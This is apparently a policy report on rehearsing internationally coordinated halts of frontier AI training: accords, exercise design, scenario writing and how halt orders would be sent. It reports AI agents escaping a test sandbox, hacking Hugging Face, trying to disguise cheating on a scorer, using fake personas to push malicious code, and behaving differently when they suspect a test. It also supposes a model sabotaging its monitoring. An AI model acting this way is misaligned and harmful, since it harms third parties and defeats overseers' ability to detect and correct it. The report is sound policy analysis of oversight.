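On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (whose AI business is xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on December 3 they agreed that the internal teams and auditors should be in place by December 31, and the minimum standards for controls by January 31.

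These commitments would help an exercise organizer a good deal, because by January each company should have a named team that knows its training runs and an outsider with some access to them. The standards meetings would be a natural place for a first tabletop exercise. But each company hires its own auditor, so auditors shouldn't be the only people judging how well their clients pause.

The accord does not cover halts. It provides for no government order to stop training, gives foreign inspectors no role and creates no legal requirements. It also leaves out much of the hardware, because Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own three of the five largest sites, are not among its six signatories, although OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent those sites, are. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but their companies did not sign, according to *‘This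 is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

The obvious U.S. government organizer is the White House's AI task force, which is led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Neither is an obvious person to order a halt, and an intelligence chief would be an awkward host for Chinese inspectors. The Commerce Department would also need to take part because it administers export controls like those that led Anthropic to suspend two models this summer.

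Efforts to recruit states could start with Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Human control comes closest to a halt, since it would mean people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The announcement doesn't mention halting training or rehearsing a halt, but it offers other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which could supply evaluators to states that have none.

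The compact is only a proposal. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to join. Both belong to the G20, but Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates do not, so Britain would have to invite them separately. Britain might also have trouble carrying out its own part. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, so a British official told to issue a halt order might have no AI statute to cite. Still, a sentence in the compact committing members to one joint tabletop exercise would be a much smaller commitment than a promise to halt.

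### What the United States tried in 2024

The nearest precedent is a pair of exercises that CISA held in 2024. The first was held that June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and lasted four hours. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists discussed a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system. They came from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, from US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency, and from some foreign governments. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on CISA's list of participants.

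CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* sets out the aims of the exercises, which were to explore what information the parties could share, examine how companies respond to an attack that unfolds in stages, find weaknesses in their plans, and assess what each side needs from the other. The series produced a playbook for handling such incidents together. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft at the second exercise, and CISA published the finished version in January 2025. The playbook is voluntary and deals with sharing information about attacks and vulnerabilities, so it doesn't help a government that wants a training run stopped. CISA kept the first scenario secret at the time but later released scenarios from the series.

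Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports a CISA official as saying that the first exercise helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact on the other side, a result worth copying. The size of that exercise is also encouraging. Suppose that each of two states fills the five government and outside roles in the table of participants and brings three developers, three providers and three site operators, for a total of 14 seats per state. With two people in each seat, the exercise would have 56 participants, about as many as met in Reston.

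In other respects the 2024 exercises were easier than a halt exercise would be. The victim of a cyberattack usually wants help, whereas a company that receives a halt order loses training time and may suspect that its competitors are still training. One participant, josephtlucas, thought "information sharing" was too broad an aim. He also warned that a group like this can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors at once, and that agencies such as the Justice and Defense departments have quite different missions and data. He found it hard to define one sharing protocol for everyone. Security specialists suit a cyber exercise, but they would be the wrong delegates for a halt exercise if they needed someone else's permission to pause a training run.

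### Choosing a host

An exercise between the United States and China alone would cover most of the computing power, and the two governments have already taken steps toward a hotline. But no neutral party would be there to run the exercise or settle disputes over what inspectors saw, and a failure could become a diplomatic incident. The two-state format therefore suits a small drill better than a first attempt at the whole chain. Such a drill could test, for example, whether each government's contact point answers the other's.

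Adding a third state makes neutral management easier. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has pitched Britain as an "honest broker", but Beijing may not see Britain that way because it is a close American ally. A fourth state that hosts other countries' chips, such as the Emirates or Malaysia, would add the cross-border problem to the exercise. But each extra state adds three steps that can fail, so a first exercise should probably include no more than four states.

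The international network of AI safety and security institutes has the right technical staff, and its members have already tested models together. But the ten members that founded it in 2024 did not include China, and the institutes evaluate models rather than order companies to stop. They would make good evaluators, but they would not be suitable stand-ins for heads of government. Almost every state accepts a UN body's right to convene a meeting, but if all 193 members had to approve the scenario, it could not be kept secret or written quickly. The UN could more usefully brief the states that had not taken part.

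Non-governmental organizations have a better record of running international exercises than one might expect. In the pandemic exercises covered by *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, planned tabletop exercises with senior health officials from the countries involved. One group consisted of Israel, Jordan and Palestine, and another included China and Vietnam. These countries already belonged to regional disease-tracking networks, which the Rockefeller Foundation had helped fund, so RAND did not have to build the relationships itself. A halt exercise would have no such network to start from. Pandemic flu also threatens every country in much the same way, whereas the leader in AI would lose more from a halt than anyone else.

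A private convener can't compel anyone to attend or to fix problems the exercise reveals. Officials may also come in a personal capacity, which makes attendance easier, but then nobody in the room could commit a government and the decision would go untested.

A first exercise would probably work best if three or four governments, including the United States and China, sent the participants, Britain or another state issued the invitations, and an American and a Chinese private institute each supplied half of the control team. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* notes that a facilitator who helps participants can bias an evaluation, so it matters that the control team is separate from the host. If an American facilitator helped only the American delegation, the Chinese delegation would have good reason to reject the scores.

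### Language, secrets and staff who leave

Hata and colleagues studied what goes wrong when outsiders plan an exercise for another country. In April 2024, disaster-medicine experts from the United States, Canada and France ran a tabletop exercise for emergency services in Toulouse, France, and the researchers then debriefed the planners. Language was a barrier despite real-time translation. The planners also struggled with time zones, changing objectives and last-minute changes to who was coming. During the exercise, some facilitators did not know the French response system well and had no way to talk to one another, and perceived bias affected communication. This is one team's account of a single exercise, but the countries involved were friendly, so planners of a halt exercise should expect at least as much trouble.

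Translating a halt message takes time and can change its meaning. A 20-minute translation would use up most of the 30 minutes that the earlier example allowed for an answer. Chinese has one common verb for suspending something (*zanting*) and another for ending it (*tingzhi*), and a company that read the second in an order might reasonably ask whether it would ever be allowed to resume. States should agree on the text in every language beforehand and use the exercise to test the parts that nobody can write in advance.

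Office hours in Washington and Beijing never overlap. In winter, nine to five in Washington is ten at night to six in the morning in Beijing. Participants in a tabletop exercise can meet in one place, but a functional exercise will always require one side to work at night, and organizers should alternate which side does.

Both companies and governments will withhold information. The number of chips in a training run, its length and how often it saves checkpoints could help a competitor estimate what a company is building. Developers could give the true figures to a few members of the control team under a confidentiality agreement, while everyone else works with invented ones. Competition lawyers would also have to approve what the companies tell each other. Governments won't reveal their best methods for spotting a hidden training run, so inspectors may do worse in an exercise than they would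 in a real halt.

Participant lists go out of date as people leave and companies are acquired. Jen Easterly, who directed CISA during the first 2024 exercise, left the agency seven months later. Two companies on the exercise's participant list, Robust Intelligence and Protect AI, have since become part of Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, respectively. Organizers should therefore invite offices rather than individuals, ask each office to bring an understudy, and check the list again shortly before every exercise.

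States outside the exercise also need to know about it, because they could mistake a drill for the real thing. A rival that sees a large cluster go idle, or intercepts an order to stop training, might conclude that a secret halt had begun or that the cluster's owner was hiding something. If organizers announce the dates, format and sites in advance, the rival will already have an innocent explanation, and invited observers can confirm it during the drill. Under the Vienna Document, a long-standing European security agreement, states give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops and invite observers once the number reaches 13,000. The RAND pandemic exercises also let some countries from outside the networks observe. Advance notice conflicts only slightly with no-notice tests, because organizers can tell foreign governments which month a drill will happen in without telling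 the duty officers which night.

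## Writing scenarios when the danger is disputed

An exercise for a nuclear accident can open with a reactor losing its coolant, and one for an oil shortage can open with a blocked shipping lane. Participants may think the event unlikely, but they agree that it would be bad and that they would recognize it. Informed people disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how it would happen, and what evidence would show that one was coming. Officials who find the opening scene far-fetched may stop taking the exercise seriously, and a real halt may need their approval.

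### What people disagree about

People disagreed about the July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

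OpenAI described the Hugging Face hack as "an outlier scenario" in which impossible test questions, very persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI wrongly thought the problem was mostly prosaic. According to the legal news service Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new tools.

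Others doubt the broader claim of danger. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Anthropic's call for an option to pause, "I don't really see the cause for concern." He thought AI writing more code showed that the technology was helpful, not that it had made a great leap. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes both men, who spoke before the July incidents and may have changed their minds since.

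The break-in also led people to favor opposite policies. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that safety advocates feared what would happen once freely downloadable models caught up, while dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI for cyber defense.

These people disagree about what the events imply for more capable models, though few dispute the basic events themselves. Log files can't resolve that disagreement, so a scenario writer needs a story that both sides can play through without conceding the argument.

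### What existing games rehearse

RAND has run hundreds of simulated AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants discuss an acute crisis for US security or the economy, led by someone playing the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council recommended a US response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes new monitoring capabilities and playbooks for the government. Participants in these games practice giving advice, but they don't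 have to sign an order or find out whether a company could obey it.

RAND has also written a scenario, "The Corked Bottle", in which the world halts AGI development after a large AI malfunction. It is one of eight imagined futures in a report on geopolitics, not an exercise for people to play. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that grew out of research at Cambridge, players run governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write AI 2027, a detailed story of how AI might develop.

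Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on October 9 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the political backlash after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress quickly. OpenAI said that its teams work through a range of scenarios that it does not treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Judging by public descriptions, no existing game has participants order a halt and then carry it out.

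### Begin after the order

The easiest way to avoid the dispute is to start the scenario after the states have ordered a 30-day halt. Participants then carry out the order, deciding which training runs it covers, who signs it in each country, and how to respond to a company that asks for two more days.

Skeptics can join this exercise without accepting that the danger is real, just as people can take part in a fire drill without believing that the building is on fire. The exercise is also realistic for most participants, since a duty officer or a cluster engineer would probably receive a real order with little explanation.

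But the exercise doesn't test the hardest decision, and its results may make the rest of the chain look better than it is. If leaders had ordered a real halt on evidence that half of them doubted, company lawyers would know about those doubts and might look for reasons to delay. Lawyers in the exercise have no such doubts to exploit.

### Use only agreed criteria

Participants can decide whether a halt is required without arguing about danger if the trigger is a test written into the agreement. For example, a mock agreement might require a halt when a model completes half of a fixed set of AI research tasks without help. Participants then decide whether the model has passed, and whose measurement counts if two evaluators disagree. A skeptic can apply the rule without agreeing that a model that passes is dangerous.

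People also disagree about how to apply written criteria. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards at a certain level of risk. Fortune (2026) reports that in February outside experts accused the company of skipping them for a model with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the rule applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. Three rival states are likely to have similar disputes over what their criteria mean. The exercise should therefore include a borderline result, because a clear pass would only require players to compare a score with a threshold.

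This design leaves out what leaders would do if the criteria for a halt were met but they saw no danger, or if they saw an obvious danger that the criteria didn't cover. The second case is quite plausible. An unreleased research model drove most of the Hugging Face break-in, and a rule that measured models only at release would not have applied to that model.

### Replay a real incident

An official told Axios that CISA's first AI exercise in 2024 used "threats we are seeing now". Halt exercises could do the same, because two suitable incidents occurred in the summer of 2026.

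In the first, OpenAI was testing how well the unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, with some safeguards off, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, and the last column lists the corresponding decisions for participants.

| Date | What happened | Decision to replay |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alarm led staff to agents that were probing the internal network and leaving each other messages. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. | Stop on a first, ambiguous alarm? |
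| July 5–7 | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took it offline, made fixes and resumed testing. | Who must agree before work resumes? |
| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet by another route and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice. | None, since participants are not told |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. | Check whether your own models did it? |
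| July 19–21 | A new alarm led OpenAI to the connection. It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and then told the public. | Whom to tell, and how soon? |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI reported that work with this family of models had stopped by July 23, and it ended training and use of the main model on July 25. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint. | When is a stop complete? |

Four weeks passed between the first alarm and the end of training. The last row is the most useful for a halt exercise, because a company that was trying to stop and had no rival to deceive still overlooked a checkpoint for six days.

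OpenAI also invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators had six days on site. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, explained that the investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

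Their report and OpenAI's came out on the same day but give different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for answers to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's view of the incident also changed over time. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the incident as mainly a security problem and later recognized that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend. Exercise designers could give one delegation OpenAI's account and another the investigators', then see whether the delegations notice the difference.

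The second incident was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behavior began on July 25, an alarm sounded on July 28, and AISI ended every run within an hour. AISI had less to lose by stopping than a company in the middle of a training run would.

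Participants in a replay could decide whether a British finding about an American model should oblige the United States to stop its developer from training a successor. The evidence would make this difficult. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

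Replays are realistic, and skeptics can't say that the events are impossible. Writers should change the company, country and dates so that participants can't recite what happened. Changing the damage is riskier. Neither incident caused serious harm, so a writer who wants to justify a halt will be tempted to add some, which brings back the assumption that skeptics reject. Replays also can't test dangers that have no precedent. Organizers do have many incidents to draw on. The Decoder reports that a METR study published in May documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

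### Commission rival scenarios

Organizers can also ask people who disagree about the danger to write one scenario each. Someone who fears losing control of AI might describe a model that sabotages its own monitoring during training, and participants would have to decide whether to stop on incomplete evidence. A skeptic might write about a false alarm, or a state that calls for a halt to catch up. Participants would then have to decide whether to refuse a halt, or to lift one while the public was still frightened.

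Skeptics should find this design the easiest to accept because they write half of it. Each author should check the other's draft for factual errors, or both may produce caricatures. But the exercise takes twice as long, and participants who know who wrote a scenario can guess how it ends. The exercise therefore can't show how they would act if they didn't know which kind of scenario they were in.

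### Hide the truth

To test that, the control team can give participants mixed evidence without telling them whether the danger is real. In some sessions it is real and in others it is a false alarm. If it were always real, a delegation could score perfectly by always voting to halt, and would learn to do so.

Suppose a piece of evidence is four times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of danger by four. A participant who started at 50% should move to 80%, and a skeptic who started at 10% should move to about 31%. Both have reasoned correctly and still disagree, but they may vote the same way. In a simple model, a halt is worth ordering if *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of danger, *L* the loss a halt would prevent and *C* the loss it would cause. If *L* is five times *C*, the threshold is 20% and both should vote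 to halt. If *L* is only twice *C*, the threshold is 50% and the skeptic should vote against it. A short halt with a small *C* therefore requires less agreement about the danger than a long one.

The exercise can also compare default rules. Under the procedure OpenAI has used since the July incident, an AI monitor alerts staff to suspicious behavior, and staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). States could run one session in which a halt goes ahead unless someone refutes the evidence and another in which training continues unless someone confirms it.

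This is the most realistic test of a decision, and a skeptic can accept it if false alarms are common enough. The proportion of false alarms is an assumption, so organizers should say it is not a forecast. They also can't tell good judgment from luck after a single session.

### Advocacy in disguise

Critics may object that a halt scenario is an argument for halting presented as a test. Its author decides what would have happened without a halt, and officials spend two days immersed in a world where AI is dangerous. The Canadian think tank CIGI ran a one-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office and then, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to act immediately, although it called its findings preliminary. AI companies have interests too, and Curi reports that executives want to shape the laws that US leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe.

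RAND's Girven defends staged crises as a way to bring "structured feedback" into a field that is still largely speculative. A game can provide feedback on how officials react to a rogue model, but it is not evidence that one will appear, and an after-action report should not cite it as such.

Organizers can publish their assumptions after the exercise. AI 2027 is a fair model because its authors published their research on key questions, explained how they wrote the story, and said they had not aimed for a particular ending. Critics can then dispute specific assumptions, though publishing them doesn't make them neutral.

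Skeptics can also co-write the scenario, with the power to strike out any AI capability that no test or incident has shown and to add injects about the downsides of a halt. Some will refuse because they don't want to lend the exercise credibility. The organizers should then report the refusal and not call the scenario balanced.

The best reply is probably to score the decision separately from its execution. Observers would mark leaders on whether they asked for the relevant evidence, gave reasons and decided in time, but not on whether they chose to halt, so a delegation that voted against a halt could still get full marks. Separate scoring does not address the complaint that rehearsing a halt makes one seem more normal. That complaint is correct, and some supporters want exercises partly for that reason.

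### A worked scenario

This invented scenario combines agreed criteria, details from the summer's incidents and a hidden truth. Alder, the leading AI developer, is based in State A, and its rival, Birch, is in State B. State C has no leading developer but hosts a data center that Alder uses. Alder is eight weeks into a twelve-week training run.

Under the mock agreement, the three states must vote on whether to halt AI training within 48 hours of a formal report that AI agents entered outside computers without permission, that no person told them to, and that their model is still in training. Five adjudicators advise on whether these criteria are met. If two of the three states vote for a halt, all three must stop training for 30 days.

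Before play starts, the control team tosses a coin to decide whether the agents acted on their own or one of Alder's contractors directed them. The second case is a false alarm under the agreement. The eight injects are the same in both versions.

| Scenario time | Inject | Decision it forces | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 08:00 | A payroll company in State B reports a break-in from Alder's test network. Nobody loses any wages. | State B: tell the others now, or investigate first? Alder: stop the test, or the training run too? | whether a person was behind it |
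| Day 1, 15:00 | Alder learns that a night engineer saw odd traffic nine days earlier and let the test continue. | Alder: admit this to State A? State A: let training go on? | whether the earlier traffic was related |
| Day 2, 09:00 | State B files a formal report. Six hours of logs are missing. Three of the five adjudicators think that the agents probably acted unprompted. | Adjudicators: is "probably" enough? | what happened in those six hours |
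| Day 3, 10:00 | State A disputes the evidence. It says that a contractor's account was active in the missing hours, hints that State B recruited the contractor, and withholds the raw data. | States B and C: wait, demand a joint examination, or prepare to vote anyway? | what the contractor was doing |
| Day 4, 09:00 | The 48 hours run out. | Each leader: halt or not? | who directed the agents, if anyone |
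| Day 5, 12:00 | All companies declare their runs stopped, but Birch's site draws 85% of its usual power. Birch says that it is serving customers. | State A: request an inspection, accuse State B, or accept this? | what Birch's chips are doing |
| Day 12, 09:00 | A research institute in State C wants to finish a halted run that could help design a vaccine during an outbreak. | All states: grant an exemption, and on what terms? | what else the finished model could do |
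| Day 26, 09:00 | Alder presents a retrained model that behaved well in 300 tests. Its written reasoning often mentions that it may be in a test. | All states: lift the halt, renew it, or let it lapse? | whether the retraining worked |

The Day 3 dispute is hard because State A is telling the truth about the account in both versions. If the coin came up heads, the contractor was only checking results. Participants can find out which version they are in by asking to interview the contractor jointly or to see the payroll company's logs, and observers note who asks. If the leaders vote against a halt on Day 4, the control team records their reasons and then announces a halt anyway, so that the exercise still tests the remaining steps.

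The power reading on Day 5 can't settle whether Birch is cheating. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that it would probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from power use alone if a well-resourced state wanted to hide it.

The control team reveals the result of the coin toss only after everyone has written down their assessments, because people who know an outcome tend to judge decisions by it.

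### When to lift the halt

Participants can't decide what to do on Day 26 unless the agreement says what would end the halt. Past treaties offer little help. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most deal instead with a state that wants to leave early.

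Finke proposes judging any condition for easing limits by four qualities, in this order: whether it tracks the real risk, whether it leaves states enough sovereignty, whether everyone can verify it, and whether it has worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but doesn't track risk, and developers can spend the time preparing to speed up again. An expert council could track risk better, but governments may not want to be bound by its opinion. For a long-term cap on training, Finke recommends a fixed period followed by conditions that a new organization sets. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. That notice would outlast a 30-day halt, so the mock agreement leaves it out.

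The mock halt lapses after 30 days unless two states vote to renew it. The states may lift it sooner if evaluators from at least two states agree that they know what caused the break-in, that the retrained model has passed 300 tests without repeating it, and that Alder's monitoring has caught a staged repeat within an hour. If the evaluators discover that the contractor was responsible, the model needs no retraining, and the states can lift the halt at once.

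The number 300 comes from the earlier formula, by which 300 straight passes put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. A smaller test would leave a much higher bound. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If a repaired model behaved well in all of another 43 runs, the upper bound would still be about 7%.

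Both figures assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and the last inject casts doubt on that assumption. Alder will say that the model has passed the 300 tests, as the agreement requires. State B may reply that the tests measured the wrong thing and ask for new ones that the model can't tell from ordinary work. If the states can't agree before the 30 days are up, training resumes by default. Skeptics will like this rule because it prevents a temporary halt from quietly becoming permanent. People who fear a catastrophe will dislike it because Alder could restart before anyone knew whether the model was safe, and because they would need to win two votes to renew the halt.

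## Exercising the transmission of a halt decision

Notification is the easiest of the four steps to test because a test message doesn't shut down any chips, and governments can send one before they have agreed on a trigger or a threshold. The exercise runs from when states decide on a halt until the last company acknowledges an order to stop. In each country, the decision has to pass from the contact point to the ministry that signs the order, and then to whoever is on duty at the companies.

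### What the message contains and who sends it

Once states have agreed on the wording, an officer only has to fill in the blanks. The table gives a worked example for the three invented states of the payroll scenario, in which State C acts as chair and sends the message.

| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Status | EXERCISE | someone stops a real training run |
| Number and time sent | 7 of 2027; March 5, 20:15 UTC | an old message, sent again, looks new |
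| Decision | States A and C voted for a halt, State B against | a state halts on one government's word |
| Scope | all runs on the agreed list, and any other run on more than 20,000 H100 equivalents; existing models may keep serving users | a company stops too much or too little |
| Stop time | checkpoint saved and run stopped by March 6, 12:00 UTC | states stop at different hours |
| Duration | 30 days, to April 5, 12:00 UTC | companies take it for a ban |
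| Legal basis | Article 4 of the mock agreement; each government adds its own statute | a ministry does not know which power to use |
| Reply | read back by 20:45 UTC; report all companies' acknowledgments by March 6, 08:45 UTC | silence passes for consent |

The stop time has to allow for every earlier step. Suppose the chair's office needs 15 minutes to prepare the message. With the limits proposed earlier (30 minutes for contact points to reply, 12 hours for companies to acknowledge their orders and 2 hours to pause), the slowest permitted halt takes 14 hours and 45 minutes. A decision at 20:00 UTC on Friday would therefore take effect by 10:45 on Saturday, and a stop time of noon leaves 75 minutes to spare. A message that required an immediate stop would put every state in breach before its officials had read it. But a developer could use a long notice period to finish a run or copy it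 elsewhere.

The agreement should name the posts that may send a halt message, and require one officer to fill it in and a second to release it. Even with this rule, anyone who broke into the chair's office could order a halt. So in the example, each state that voted for the halt also confirms its vote separately, and contact points act only after receiving two confirmations.

### Checking that the message is genuine

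A digital signature shows whose key signed a message and whether anyone has since changed even one character. The sender's device uses a secret key to compute the signature from the text, and receivers check it with a matching public key. But the signature can't show that the person using the key had the authority to use it. The receiving officer should also call the sender back, on a number already on file and never one given in the message, and ask for a code from a sealed list. Recognizing the sender's voice is not enough, since AI can imitate voices.

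States might order a halt because AI agents had broken into computers, as OpenAI's did in July. In that case, the ordinary network could be compromised too. States would be wise to keep the keys and code lists offline and to have at least one channel that does not use the internet.

While the checks continue, the officer can wake the officials who would sign the order but should not pass on any instruction to stop. If the message turns out to be forged, the only harm is that a few people were woken unnecessarily.

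An automatic receipt proves only that a machine got the message, so the contact point should read back the scope, stop time and duration, and the sender should confirm them. The ministry then sends its order to each developer and its compute provider at the same time, so that the provider can act if the developer doesn't answer. Each developer and provider needs a duty desk that is staffed at all hours and authorized to accept an order.

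### The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, the closest thing so far to a line for halt messages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, described the channel as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. Both governments announced an agreement less than a week later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

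Each government described the channel in one sentence. According to the American fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to "AI incidents" instead. In the same texts, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House scheduled the dialogue's next exchange "by November 2026", while China scheduled it "in November 2026".

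Neither sentence names an office, defines an incident, sets a response time or obliges anyone to reply. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

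Even the responsible Chinese office is hard to identify from outside. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge but didn't name it, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service. Securities Times reported from a commerce ministry briefing that the first AI talks had taken place within the two countries' trade consultations. Even if trade officials negotiate a channel, someone else will probably have to answer it at night.

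No known public report shows that a separate session of the dialogue took place in November. Bessent had said on November 10 that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance it, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on November 19. In China's account, Xi called for more communication on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control (Xiong 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The main AI result Bessent reported was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither account mentions the incident channel, and neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military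 AI*). On November 24 the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, still described the dialogue as due that month. So the gaps in the September texts have not been publicly filled. The leaders' next chance to fill them is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel would carry alerts rather than orders, and adding halt messages to it now might deter people who would accept something more modest. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited information about incidents, including discussions of public material. A test message containing no information would be an even smaller start, and it would force each government to decide who answers.

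### How older systems test their lines

The Washington–Moscow hotline shows that two rivals can routinely test a line without discussing anything. They set it up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried text, and each side wrote in its own language. Operators tested it every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent passages from Chekhov. One of the first American tests was the typists' sentence about a quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet, and Soviet translators reportedly asked what it meant.

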